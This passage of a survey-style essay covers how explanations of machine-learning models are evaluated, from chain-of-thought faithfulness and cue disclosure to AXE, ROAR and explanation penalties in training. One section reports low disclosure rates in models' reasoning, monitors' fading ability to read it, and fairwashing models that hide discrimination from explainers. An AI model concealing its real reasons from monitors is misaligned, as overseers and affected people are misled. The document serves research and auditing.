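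But these other tests measure whether the reasoning affected the answer, and reasoning can do that without mentioning the original cause. Suppose the postcode leads the bank's language model to write a harsh assessment of the applicant's income, and that assessment leads to the refusal. Deleting the assessment would change the outcome, so the explanation would pass the test, but the applicant would not learn that the postcode mattered. Zaman and Srivastava's own results suggest that this happens, since part of a cue's effect can reach the answer through reasoning that never mentions the cue.

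They also generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the cue. If n responses followed the cue and c of them mentioned it, then

$$\text{faithful@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over questions. For one model and a professor's opinion, this came close to 0.9 with 16 responses. Zaman and Srivastava see the increase as a sign of incompleteness, because a model that could not report the cue would not do so on any attempt. The measure rises with k whenever a model ever mentions the cue, however. A model that did so in 13 per cent of its responses would reach 89 per cent in 16 attempts, but an applicant receives one explanation. For cues in the formatting or metadata, extra attempts hardly helped.

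The omission can be harmful even if the text is described as incomplete. The cue test counts only answers that the cue appears to have changed, so unless the answer switched by accident, the explanation leaves out the factor that decided it. A person contesting a refusal needs to know that factor, though someone checking a calculation may not.

### Changing what the explanation cites

If an explanation names a feature as the reason for an answer, changing that feature should usually change the answer. Karvonen and colleagues built a program that uses this principle to investigate odd behavior in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was describing a short piece of code with two inputs named "max" and "min". It misstated the range of numbers the code could produce in 26 of 30 responses. One possible explanation was that the names had misled the model. When the program renamed the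 inputs "a" and "b", which left the arithmetic unchanged, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, which supports the explanation. Comparing one response before the change with one after would have given much weaker evidence, because the model sometimes gave the right range under the old names too.

Teofili and colleagues applied this kind of test to counterfactuals that models wrote about their own answers. The models had to decide whether two database records described the same thing, such as a camera sold by two shops, and then propose changes to the records that would reverse the decision. When the researchers made the changes and asked again, the decision reversed in 63 to 81 per cent of cases. If the bank's model were equally unreliable, 19 to 37 per cent of applicants who followed its advice exactly would be refused again.

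A model's explanation can be true even if changing the feature it cites does not change the answer. If an applicant's debt and district are each enough for a refusal, an explanation that cites the debt is true, but the model would still refuse the applicant if the debt were cleared. An evaluator can detect this by changing the features together as well as separately.

### Predicting the model's next answer

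An explanation can also be judged by how well it helps someone predict the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does this in two phases. A predictor P first sees a question x, the model's answer y and an altered question x′, and predicts the model's answer to x′. It then predicts again with the explanation e:

$$\hat y^{(1)}=P(x,y,x'),\qquad \hat y^{(2)}=P(x,y,e,x')$$

If a predictor correctly guesses the model's answers to 60 of 100 altered questions without explanations and 72 with them, the explanations raise its accuracy by 12 percentage points. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses people and language models as predictors and compares reasoning written before the answer with justifications written after it.

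This test doesn't require a judge to decide what counts as an admission, but the result depends on the predictor. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behavior, then gave the explanations to other models that tried to predict that behavior. Weak predictors improved, but strong ones got worse because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. An evaluator who tested only weak predictors would have recommended explanations that mislead better-informed readers.

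Tools for reading the model's internal activity did not help either. Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong predictor three such tools, including sparse autoencoders, and none improved on a predictor given only the conversation. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature and the behavior, but almost never showed that one caused the other. Editing the prompt could reveal the cause of every behavior in this test, so the result may not hold for harder cases.

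### One answer explained under three prompts

Teofili and colleagues also tested stability on three models and ten datasets. They requested explanations with a plain instruction, with ten worked examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step. They compared how the explanations ranked the features using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. At 0.5, two rankings order a quarter of feature pairs differently. Tau was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5.

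Repeating the experiment changed the average scores very little, so the instability comes mainly from the prompts. A different prompt can also change how a model reaches its answer, so two different explanations may both be right. But the models' two kinds of explanation often conflicted within a single response, and a difference in prompts can't justify that. When the models explained their decisions word by word, on average at most 5 per cent of the words they proposed to change were among those they had scored as most important.

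The study measured faithfulness by deleting the highest-ranked features step by step and recording how quickly the model's accuracy fell. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better. When the features were whole fields of a record, such as title or price, the models' own explanations scored 0.15 to 0.32, while established post-hoc methods stayed below 0.1. Post-hoc methods also did better on counterfactuals, 82 to 100 per cent of which reversed the decision. CERTA, the method that always reached 100 per cent, alters a record until the model's decision flips, so its design should produce a perfect score.

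That reliability requires many calls to the language model for each explanation, which Teofili and colleagues consider too expensive. Their compromise, ELLMER, takes the features the model ranks highest under the three prompts, keeps those named most often, and runs a post-hoc method on these alone. It uses the model's own explanations only to choose which features to test, and the evidence that those features matter comes from changing the inputs. ELLMER came close to the quality of the full methods at as little as a tenth of the cost.

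### Justifications for different groups

The quality of attributions can differ by gender, and written justifications might also differ between groups. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) used 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk, each in two versions that differed only in a signal of the person's group, such as a name. Five language models explained the decisions, producing 400 pairs of explanations. The study compared each pair on eight measures: length, number of distinct reasons, sentiment, hedging, reading level, variety of vocabulary, use of specialist terms, and how much the text changed when the model had to justify the opposite decision. The scenarios stated the decision in advance, so the study concerns how models justify decisions, not whether they report their own reasons faithfully.

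Veldanda reports significant disparities on all eight measures. The largest were in lexical complexity, measured by reading level (d = 0.856), and in hedging (d = 0.810). These figures are not evidence that the models treat groups differently. For a measure m, the disparity between explanations A and B is an absolute value:

$$\Delta_m=|m(e_A)-m(e_B)|$$

The disparities ignore direction and can't be negative. The significance test checks whether they are typically above zero, and almost any two different texts will produce a positive number, so the result will almost always be significant. Any 400 positive numbers, however small, give a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁷, roughly what Veldanda reports for several measures.

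The effect sizes are no more informative. Veldanda's d is the mean disparity divided by its standard deviation. If the differences between paired texts were pure noise with a normal distribution, d would be

$$\frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sqrt{1-2/\pi}}\approx1.32$$

which is higher than any of the eight reported values.

The paired explanations differed in length by 30 words on average. The right baseline for this difference is how much explanations for the same group vary. If explanations for two men with similar names differed by 28 words, the change of group would have added only 2. Veldanda collected one explanation per version, at a setting that makes a model's output nearly repeatable, so the study has no such baseline. An auditor could create one by using several names from each group or by sampling several responses to each prompt.

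Signed differences are better evidence, because random variation tends to cancel out. Veldanda reports 25, covering five measures and five kinds of group. Four were significant at the 5 per cent level, where chance alone would produce about one. Women received explanations that were 17 words longer than men's and gave more distinct reasons. Muslim applicants received 1.55 fewer reasons than Christian applicants (p = .032), and their explanations had a slightly higher reading level. The difference in the number of reasons deserves a follow-up, but it is based on eight scenarios and would not be significant after correction for 25 tests. This analysis does not include hedging, so the study does not show which groups, if any, receive more hedged explanations.

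The average difference in length was 74 words for Qwen3 32B but only 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. Veldanda limited each response to 512 tokens and removed any reasoning before scoring, so some explanations may have been short because the reasoning used up most of the limit. Even if that is the cause, a bank with the same limit would send some applicants a nearly empty explanation.

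### Reading a model's reasoning for signs of danger

Developers also have a person or another model check a model's written reasoning for signs of harmful intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends this alongside other safeguards, but warns that it misses some misbehavior and may stop working as developers change how they build models.

The higher the disclosure rate, the more reassurance a reader can take from reasoning that looks innocent. Suppose an improper influence decides 100 of 1,000 answers, and every admission of influence is true. At a disclosure rate of 70 per cent, 930 answers come with innocent-looking reasoning, and 30 of those (3.2 per cent) are affected. At 25 per cent, the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.7 per cent are affected, not much below the original 10 per cent. In Anthropic's 2025 study, rates were below 2 per cent when training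 had rewarded models for exploiting cues, and at that level innocent-looking reasoning provides almost no reassurance. An admission is useful at any of these rates because it gives the reader something specific to investigate.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from two imperfect indicators that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the models it tests before release. Newer models may therefore have lower disclosure rates than those measured on older models, so evaluators need to repeat the tests with each release.

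## Whether the measures are sound

Every result so far depends on a score, and nobody can check most of these scores against a right answer. But researchers can build a model whose reasons they know, such as a classifier that uses only race, and see whether the true explanation scores best. They can score a worthless explanation, such as random highlighting, and see whether it scores badly. They can also check whether the conclusions a reader would draw from a high-scoring explanation hold in other cases.

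Many researchers introduce explanation methods without testing them systematically. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of about 300 papers that introduced such methods. One in three evaluated its method only with anecdotes, and one in seven ran a user study.

### Removing features creates strange inputs

Comprehensiveness and similar scores may register a drop merely because the altered input is strange, as Sundararajan and colleagues warned. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A standard image network classified 76.7 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent when they replaced a random 90 per cent of each photograph's pixels with an average color. New networks trained on photographs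 altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. The missing pixels therefore account for only about 13 of the 76 points lost, and the strangeness of the images for most of the rest.

ROAR (remove and retrain) tests an explanation method by deleting the pixels it ranks highest from every training and test image, training a new network and measuring its accuracy. A good ranking should cause a large drop. The first test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, ranked in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as useless features were removed, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

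On three sets of photographs, gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad did worse than a single map, but two variants, one that squares its noisy maps and one that takes their variance, did far better. The experiment took a lot of computation, because testing 18 rankings at five levels of removal on three datasets, with five networks each, requires 1,350 training runs.

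Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the explanations. Suppose the bank's model relies on postcode. A model retrained without it could use income, which is correlated with postcode, and lose little accuracy. ROAR would then give a correct explanation a poor score. A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the deleted region. If an explanation outlines a bird exactly, deleting those pixels leaves a bird-shaped patch, which may partly explain why so many heat maps did no better than random removal.

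Softer masking is meant to make the altered input less strange, so that retraining is unnecessary. For example, the soft scores in the gender study by Dhaini and colleagues blank out words only partly. On sentences about stereotypes, they showed far fewer gender differences than the ordinary scores did. But a partly blanked word is not a real input either, so the soft result is not necessarily the right one.

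### Explanations that ignore the model

In 2018 Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simpler check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The evaluator replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers and recomputes the explanation. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot have depended on what the network learned. Guided Backprop failed because its maps stayed much the same when the layers nearest the output were randomized. This fits the later finding that its maps barely differed between a network that relied on a hospital tag and one that did not.

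Such maps can still look convincing. A simple edge filter, which Hooker and colleagues used as a control, traces the outlines in a photograph without using any network. Its output for a picture of a dog looks like an explanation of the answer "dog".

Passing the randomisation test does little to show that a method explains a model. A program that converted the model's weights into a pattern of dots would pass, because randomising the weights would completely change the pattern, but it would explain nothing. The test is useful for rejecting methods but cannot rank those that pass.

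### Measures that disagree

Dembinsky and colleagues classify their 41 groups of scores by the type of explanation, how much context the evaluation needs, and the quality the score is meant to measure. The seven qualities they list are parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. The list does not include equality between groups of people, so anyone interested in inclusiveness has to compute the scores separately for each group. Timo Speith, however, found nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications. His talk is included in *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report on a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany.

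Whether two explanations agree depends on how agreement is measured. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers derived six measures of agreement from the interviews. SHAP and LIME might, for example, disagree about the bank's refusal, with SHAP giving postcode +0.25, income +0.12, debt +0.10 and years in the job −0.07, and LIME giving income +0.30, postcode +0.20, debt −0.05 and years in the job −0.02.

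| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top three features in common | 1.00 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 0.83 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order | 0.80 |
| Sign agreement | Top three in common, with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Top three in common, in the same position | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Top three in common, with the same sign and position | 0.00 |

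In Krishna and colleagues' experiments, the amount of disagreement also depended on the data. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when compared region by region, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of responses the practitioners used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or said they had no way of deciding.

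Scores meant to measure the same quality can conflict. Two common faithfulness scores both alter features and record how much the model's output changes. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) alters the features the explanation ranks highest, so a large change is good. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) alters those it ranks lowest, so a small change is good. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applied both scores to ten models whose true explanations were known. For six of the models, PGI and PGU gave opposite results on whether the true explanation was better than a false one.

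### Raising a score without improving the explanation

The bank could explain its refusal by stating that the model's estimate was 0.60. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give this kind of explanation, which merely repeats the output, as an example of one that is perfectly faithful and obviously useless. Readers would notice that trick, but others are harder to see. As Rawal and colleagues point out, an evaluator can define PGI's alterations so that it imitates LIME or SHAP exactly, and the imitated method then gets a perfect score. Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control the amount of disagreement, so high agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

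Some scores don't change when an explanation gets better or worse. For linear models, evaluators often treat the weights as the correct explanation. Rawal and colleagues consider a model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two features. Any explanation that gives both features positive importance, and the first more than the second, gets full marks for rank and sign. It would also get full marks if the weights were 0.99 and 0.98, or 0.99 and 0.01, so an explanation that presents the features as almost equally important can score perfectly even when one weight is 99 times the other.

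### AXE and the fairwashing test

Rawal and colleagues' alternative, AXE, measures how well the features that an explanation names predict the model's output. For each case, the procedure takes the n features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the k real cases that are most similar on those features alone. The model's most common output among these neighbours becomes the prediction ŷ. AXE is the share of the ν cases in which ŷ matches the model's actual output m(x):

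$$\text{AXE}_n^k=\frac1\nu\sum_{i=1}^{\nu}\mathbf 1\bigl[\hat y_i=m(x_i)\bigr]$$

For example, if an explanation names income and the model refused four of the five applicants with the most similar incomes, AXE predicts a refusal. PGI would instead change the applicant's income and rerun the model. Because AXE uses only real cases, a model cannot influence the score by behaving differently on unrealistic inputs.

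The 2026 paper tests this on the attack by Slack and colleagues, in which a discriminatory model behaves harmlessly when it detects LIME's or SHAP's artificial inputs. Rawal and colleagues used the same three datasets to build ten such models, all of which based their decisions about real inputs on race or sex. The researchers then wrote explanations that each named one feature, either the protected attribute or one of the harmless features (foils) that the attack uses as cover.

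| Measure | Models for which the true explanation beat every foil |
|---|---|
| AXE | 10 of 10 |
| PGI | 7 of 10 |
| PGU | 3 of 10 |

AXE scored the true explanations from 0.955 to 1.000 and the foils from 0.680 to 0.765, a clear separation. PGU failed seven times, each by 0.02 or less, so these failures are closer to ties than to wrong answers. PGI's record looks worse when the comparison includes explanations that named some other feature, because the true explanation then ranked first for only four models.

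The test shows that AXE resists an attack, but that resistance follows from AXE's design. The test doesn't cover image classifiers retrained to give misleading heat maps, or surrogate models that make the original model look better than it is. It also scored handwritten explanations instead of the output of LIME or SHAP. Each model relied on a single feature, which made its decisions unusually easy to predict from that feature.

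A more serious problem is that AXE can't reliably tell which of two closely correlated features a model uses. In the earlier loan example, tax was always 40 per cent of income. Applicants with similar incomes therefore pay similar tax, so after rescaling AXE gives the two features identical scores, whichever the model uses. If postcode tracked race closely, an explanation that cited postcode would score almost as well as one that cited race. The foils in this test were mostly unrelated to the protected attribute. Rawal and colleagues write that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes, but it determines only whether those attributes predict the model's decisions.

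AXE also ignores the sign and size of the attributions, except to pick the top n. It has no threshold for an acceptable score, so an auditor who received only the fairwashed explanation might accept 0.76. To avoid this, the auditor should also score an explanation that names the protected attribute and compare the two scores. The published algorithm does not exclude a case from its own neighbours. If k = 1 and no two cases are alike, every explanation would score 1, so evaluators should exclude it.

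### A language model as the reader

Scores computed from a model's outputs cannot measure whether people find an explanation clear or useful. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate explanations from five methods, including SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals. It scored each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how far the explanation helps someone take the right next step). Prompted to answer as a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user without technical knowledge, GPT-5.4 produced more than 17,000 sets of ratings.

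To check the ratings, the researchers recruited 48 people online. The main comparison uses four text explanations of one case about a phone company's customer, each rated on eight qualities. This gives 32 pairs of average ratings, one human and one from GPT-5.4, with a rank correlation of 0.693. The correlation could be high even if people and GPT-5.4 disagreed about which explanation was better, for example if both gave high marks for clarity and low marks for transparency. Correlations for single qualities measure agreement about the explanations directly, and they range from 1.000 for simplicity and transparency to −0.894 for actionability. But each uses only four explanations, and two rankings of four items match perfectly by chance once in 24 times.

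GPT-5.4's marks for faithfulness deserve particular caution because they had almost no relationship with a score based on removing features (−0.127) but a strong one with stability (up to 0.749). Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest that part of the link with stability may reflect a general difference between SHAP and LIME, since SHAP was more stable and got higher marks. The input also named the explanation method and the type of model, so GPT-5.4 may have rated their reputations rather than the explanations. Swapping the labels on the explanations would test this.

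Simulated readers cannot yet replace readers from excluded groups. The study averaged the ratings of its four personas before comparing them with people's ratings, so it did not test whether the simulated manager rates as a real manager does. The end-user persona gave the lowest marks for clarity, but its prompt described it as having no technical background and wanting "a clear, simple explanation". A persona for a blind reader or a reader from another culture would also depend on assumptions about such people in the prompt and the language model, and one earlier study found outdated stereotypes in AI advice to Japanese users. Participants with sight loss in the traffic trial struggled with tables, but a language model that receives a table as text might never have that problem.

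Simulation is more defensible for screening hundreds of explanations before people test a few, as Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend. Their 48 participants cost £312 at £6.50 each, so cost is a weak reason to skip the human test for general readers. Blind readers are harder to recruit, but simulations of them are also the hardest to check.

### What an explanation can rule out

Günther and colleagues ask a more basic question than any of these scores: whether an explanation tells the reader anything about the model beyond its output. Let F be the set of all models that the reader considers possible. After seeing the output for a case x₀, the reader can discard every model that would have given a different one, which leaves F_predict. After seeing the explanation, the reader can also discard every model for which that explanation would be wrong, which leaves F_explain. The explanation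 is non-trivial if this second step removes at least one model. It is informative if, for a random sample S of n cases,

$$\Pr_{S\sim P^n}\bigl(F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

This means there is some chance that the explanation rules out a pattern of outputs on the sample that was possible before.

Suppose a bank tells an applicant that they would be approved with 5,000 more in income. If the model could be arbitrarily complex, it might approve the application at that income but refuse it with 5,010 more. The applicant can therefore be certain of the decision only for an income exactly 5,000 higher, with everything else unchanged. The main theorems extend this reasoning to other explanations.

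| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows it is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with limited slopes | A function whose slopes are limited and change gradually |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree with a stated maximum depth |
| Counterfactual found by ordinary search | A tree of any depth or any continuous function | A tree with a stated maximum depth |

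Collecting more explanations does not help, because any finite number of them leaves the rest of a sufficiently complex model unrestricted. Two kinds of explanation are still informative about complex models. The first is a counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest, since every smaller change must leave the decision as it was, but practical search programs do not give that guarantee. The second is a rule that always holds, such as "everyone in this district with an income under 35,000 is refused".

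Ulrike von Luxburg, a co-author of the paper, is scheduled to present this conclusion on 9 December 2026 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The abstract published by NeurIPS (2026) casts doubt on using post-hoc explanations of complex models to meet legal requirements such as those of the European AI Act. It proposes adding concrete, valid interpretations to these explanations. For instance, the bank could guarantee that its advice still holds if the applicant's debts change by up to 500.

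The result is less damaging in practice than it sounds, because the definition counts only what the reader can rule out with certainty, whereas an auditor can settle for high probability. If the bank's advice still works for 480 of 500 randomly chosen applicants after small changes to their files, it works for about 96 per cent of such applicants, give or take 2 points, however complex the model is. Günther and colleagues leave this kind of argument to future research.

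Being "informative" is also a weak requirement. SHAP meets it for trees of any stated depth, but the proof uses a sample with more cases than the tree can have leaves, and a tree of depth 20 can have about a million leaves. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient, and their theorems cover only tabular data.

### What an audit should report

An audit should report each group's size, its score and a margin of error, with the worst group next to the overall mean. For the earlier surrogate with an overall fidelity of 0.93, the report would look like this:

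| Group | People | Fidelity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.95 | 0.94–0.96 |
| B | 100 | 0.75 | 0.67–0.83 |

The gap is 20 points, with an interval from about 11 to 29, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Auditors should also use several explanation methods and at least two measures with different weaknesses, such as one that alters inputs and one that, like AXE, does not. A random explanation scored the same way provides a baseline. Auditors should choose the measures in advance and publish all the results. If two methods are equally good and each of ten independent measures favors one at random, a company has a 99.9 per cent chance of finding at least one measure that favors its own method.

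Popoola and Sheppard propose a six-step workflow that begins with automated measures and ends with a study of human readers. It is designed to detect three causes of unequal explanations: poor representation of a group in the data, a mismatch between the explanation method and the model, and differences in what people can do with an explanation. They warn that fair explanations do not make a model fair, so the audit should also report the model's decisions by group.

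In the Dagstuhl proposals, Stumpf and colleagues recommend asking people how well they think they understand the model, testing what they actually understand, and comparing the two, because people who overestimate their understanding may rely on the system too much. They also recommend checking that an explanation is technically sound before any user study. That order saves effort, but a second measure should confirm a poor score before the study is cancelled, since an explanation can fail a removal test merely because the altered inputs were strange.

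They also advise analysing each question separately instead of only adding up the correct answers. If everyone in a group can name the reason for a refusal but only half know how to contest it, the group's average of 75 per cent looks respectable but hides the problem that matters most to them.

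## Using the measures in training

Developers can use a measure of explanation quality to improve explanations as well as to audit them. They can refit the surrogate that explains a model, retrain the model, or train several models and pick the one whose explanations score best. Refitting the surrogate doesn't change the model's decisions, but the other two approaches can change them, including decisions such as who gets a loan.

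Refitting and retraining usually mean minimizing a sum of two terms:

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,P(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. The task loss is the error in the outputs. For a model, the outputs are compared with the right answers, and for a surrogate, with the outputs of the model it approximates. The penalty P is high when explanations do badly on the chosen measure, and λ sets how much extra error the developer will accept to lower it. Suppose one version of the bank's model has a task loss of 0.40 and a penalty of 0.30, and another has 0.43 and 0.10. With λ = 0.1, training selects the first version because its total is lower (0.43 against 0.44). Raising λ to 1 makes the second version's total lower (0.53 against 0.70), so training selects that one instead.

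### Refitting the surrogate

Balagopalan and colleagues tried two ways of refitting. For LIME, they refitted each local model with more weight on the cases it had got wrong. When LIME explained neural networks, this narrowed the AUROC gaps between groups on three of the four datasets, though gaps of 1 to 2 points remained in some cases. It made no difference on the reoffending data.

For decision trees that imitate the whole model, duplicating cases from the smaller groups until all groups were the same size did not reliably narrow the gaps. For the logistic regression on the intensive-care data, it widened the gap substantially. One likely reason is that the method assumes small groups get the worst explanations. In the original audit, the majority had the lowest fidelity at least as often as the smallest group, so the duplication may have given extra weight to people who already had better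 explanations.

LaundryML, the fairwashing program described earlier, also fits a surrogate with a penalty, but its penalty favors surrogates that look fair. An auditor who receives a refitted surrogate therefore needs to know which penalty the owner used.

### Penalizing reliance on irrelevant features

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, changed the model instead. An expert marks the features that should not matter, and training penalizes the slope of the output with respect to them:

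$$L=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term rewards correct answers, where y is 1 for the correct class and ŷ is the model's probability for each class. The second term penalizes the use of irrelevant features, where A is 1 if the expert has marked feature d as irrelevant to case n, and 0 otherwise. The third term keeps the model's weights small. Ross and colleagues penalize irrelevant features rather than reward relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how steep the slope for a relevant feature should be.

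They tested this on images of handwritten digits with a small gray square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6 per cent of the training images right but only 55 per cent of the test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to about the 96 per cent that the same network reached on digits without squares. The penalty does not measure accuracy on images with random squares, so this is good evidence that it changed what the network relied on and not just the network's explanations.

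Developers normally choose the λ₁ that gives the best accuracy on held-back data. This fails here if those data contain the same misleading squares, because accuracy is then highest with no penalty. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size.

The formula also has a weakness for models with two classes. If p is the probability of one class and z is the model's raw score (the log-odds), the slope inside the penalty equals (1 − 2p) times the slope of z. At p = 0.5 it is zero, however strongly the model relies on the marked feature. In the bank's case, applicants on the borderline between approval and refusal would add nothing to the penalty, although they are the ones for whom postcode is most likely to decide the outcome. Penalties on other applicants would still tend to reduce the model's use of postcode, because the same weights apply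 to everyone.

The method needs someone who already knows which feature is spurious, though it may not need much of their time. On artificial images where either of two rules gave the correct label, marking 50 examples, about 0.2 per cent of the data, made the network switch rules, provided that every training step included some marked examples. A greater difficulty is that a model penalized for using postcode can switch to other features that carry the same information.

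### Penalizing unstable attributions

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, penalize attributions that a small change to the input can alter:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Bigl[\ell(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\bigl\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\bigr\|_1\Bigr]$$

Integrated Gradients here starts from the original image x, ends at an altered image x′, and divides the change in the loss ℓ among the pixels. The penalty is the sum of the absolute values of these contributions. Each training step searches for the altered image with the largest penalty, then adjusts the model to reduce that penalty.

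If the contributions kept their signs, they would add up to the change in loss, ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x). With λ = 1, the objective would then be the loss on the worst nearby image. This is the standard objective of adversarial training, which aims to make predictions hard to attack. Adversarial training therefore also controls attributions, but only weakly, because a contribution of +5 from one pixel and −5 from another cancel out in the objective.

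These are the results for photographs of flowers. The last two columns compare attributions before and after an attack.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Top 1,000 pixels that stayed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 0% | 8% | 0.50 |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 41.9% | 56% | 0.78 |
| Attribution penalty | 85.3% | 24.3% | 65% | 0.76 |
| Both | 82.4% | 47.1% | 66% | 0.80 |

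Adversarial training alone produced most of the improvement in stability. Chen and colleagues report that their models' attributions were consistently more robust than those of adversarially trained models. This holds for the combined version on all four datasets, but the attribution penalty alone gave a lower rank correlation than adversarial training did on two of them. Compared with ordinary training, their two versions lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 5.7 points. When training on handwritten digits ended, the penalty was still 10 to 20 times the ordinary loss, so the optimization had not fully succeeded.

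Later work varied the penalty. *FAR* (2020) presents a general objective that includes adversarial training and the penalties of Chen and colleagues as special cases. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) penalizes the angle between the original and the altered attribution, so a model cannot lower the penalty by shrinking all its attributions.

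### Why adversarial training makes gradients readable

Gradient maps of ordinary image networks often look like scattered noise, while those of adversarially trained networks tend to follow the outlines of objects. A linear model shows why. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, they can move the model's score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose one model uses 1,000 pixels with weights of 0.01, and another uses ten pixels with weights of 0.1. A change of 0.03 per pixel can move the first model's score by 0.3 but the second's by only 0.03. If the two predict equally well, adversarial training favors the second. The gradient of a linear model is its weights, so the second model's map shows ten clear pixels instead of 1,000 faint ones.

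Readable gradients are not necessarily more faithful. The noisy and clean maps both give correct slopes, but for different networks, and the network with the noisy map relies on many faint patterns. Adversarial training makes the explanation more plausible by changing what the model uses. It may also make the gradient valid over a wider area around the input, which would make the explanation more faithful for a reader who applies it to similar cases. Chen and colleagues measured stability, not faithfulness, and warn that a robust attribution is not necessarily correct.

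They also suggest that training for robust attributions may help remove spurious features. This seems doubtful for a feature like the hospital tag on an X-ray. The tag is large and has high contrast, so an imperceptible change cannot erase it. A model can therefore rely on the tag and still have very stable attributions.

### Equal plausibility in hate-speech detection

Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, try to make explanations equally plausible for posts about different groups. Their method, Fair-REF, uses about 20,000 social media posts in which people highlighted the words that made a post hateful or offensive. They score each explanation by how well it ranks the highlighted words above the others, with 1 as a perfect score. They then average the scores within each of eight target groups,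 such as women and refugees. The explanation gap is the best group's average minus the worst group's.

Talukdar and colleagues do not train on this gap directly because it depends on the explanation method and takes a maximum over groups. Neither rules this out, since Chen and colleagues trained through Integrated Gradients and a maximum has a slope almost everywhere. The harder problem is that the score depends on rankings. If an insult has an attribution of 0.40 and the next word 0.30, raising the insult's attribution to 0.41 does not change the ranking. The score's slope is zero there, so it cannot guide training.

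Fair-REF therefore minimizes a substitute:

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\ L_{\text{task}}+0.2\,L_{\text{rat}}-0.5\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

The second term trains an additional output to predict which words people highlighted. The third uses an adversary, a small classifier with its own weights φ that predicts the target group from the language model's internal representation of the post. The adversary learns to reduce its error L_adv, while the language model learns to increase it by removing information about the group. A model with less information about the group may also have more equal explanations, but the objective does not guarantee this.

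| Training of RoBERTa | Plausibility (Integrated Gradients) | Gap (Integrated Gradients) | Gap (SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.55 | 0.058 | 0.049 |
| With highlighted words | 0.58 | 0.052 | 0.043 |
| With adversary | 0.56 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| With both | 0.59 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

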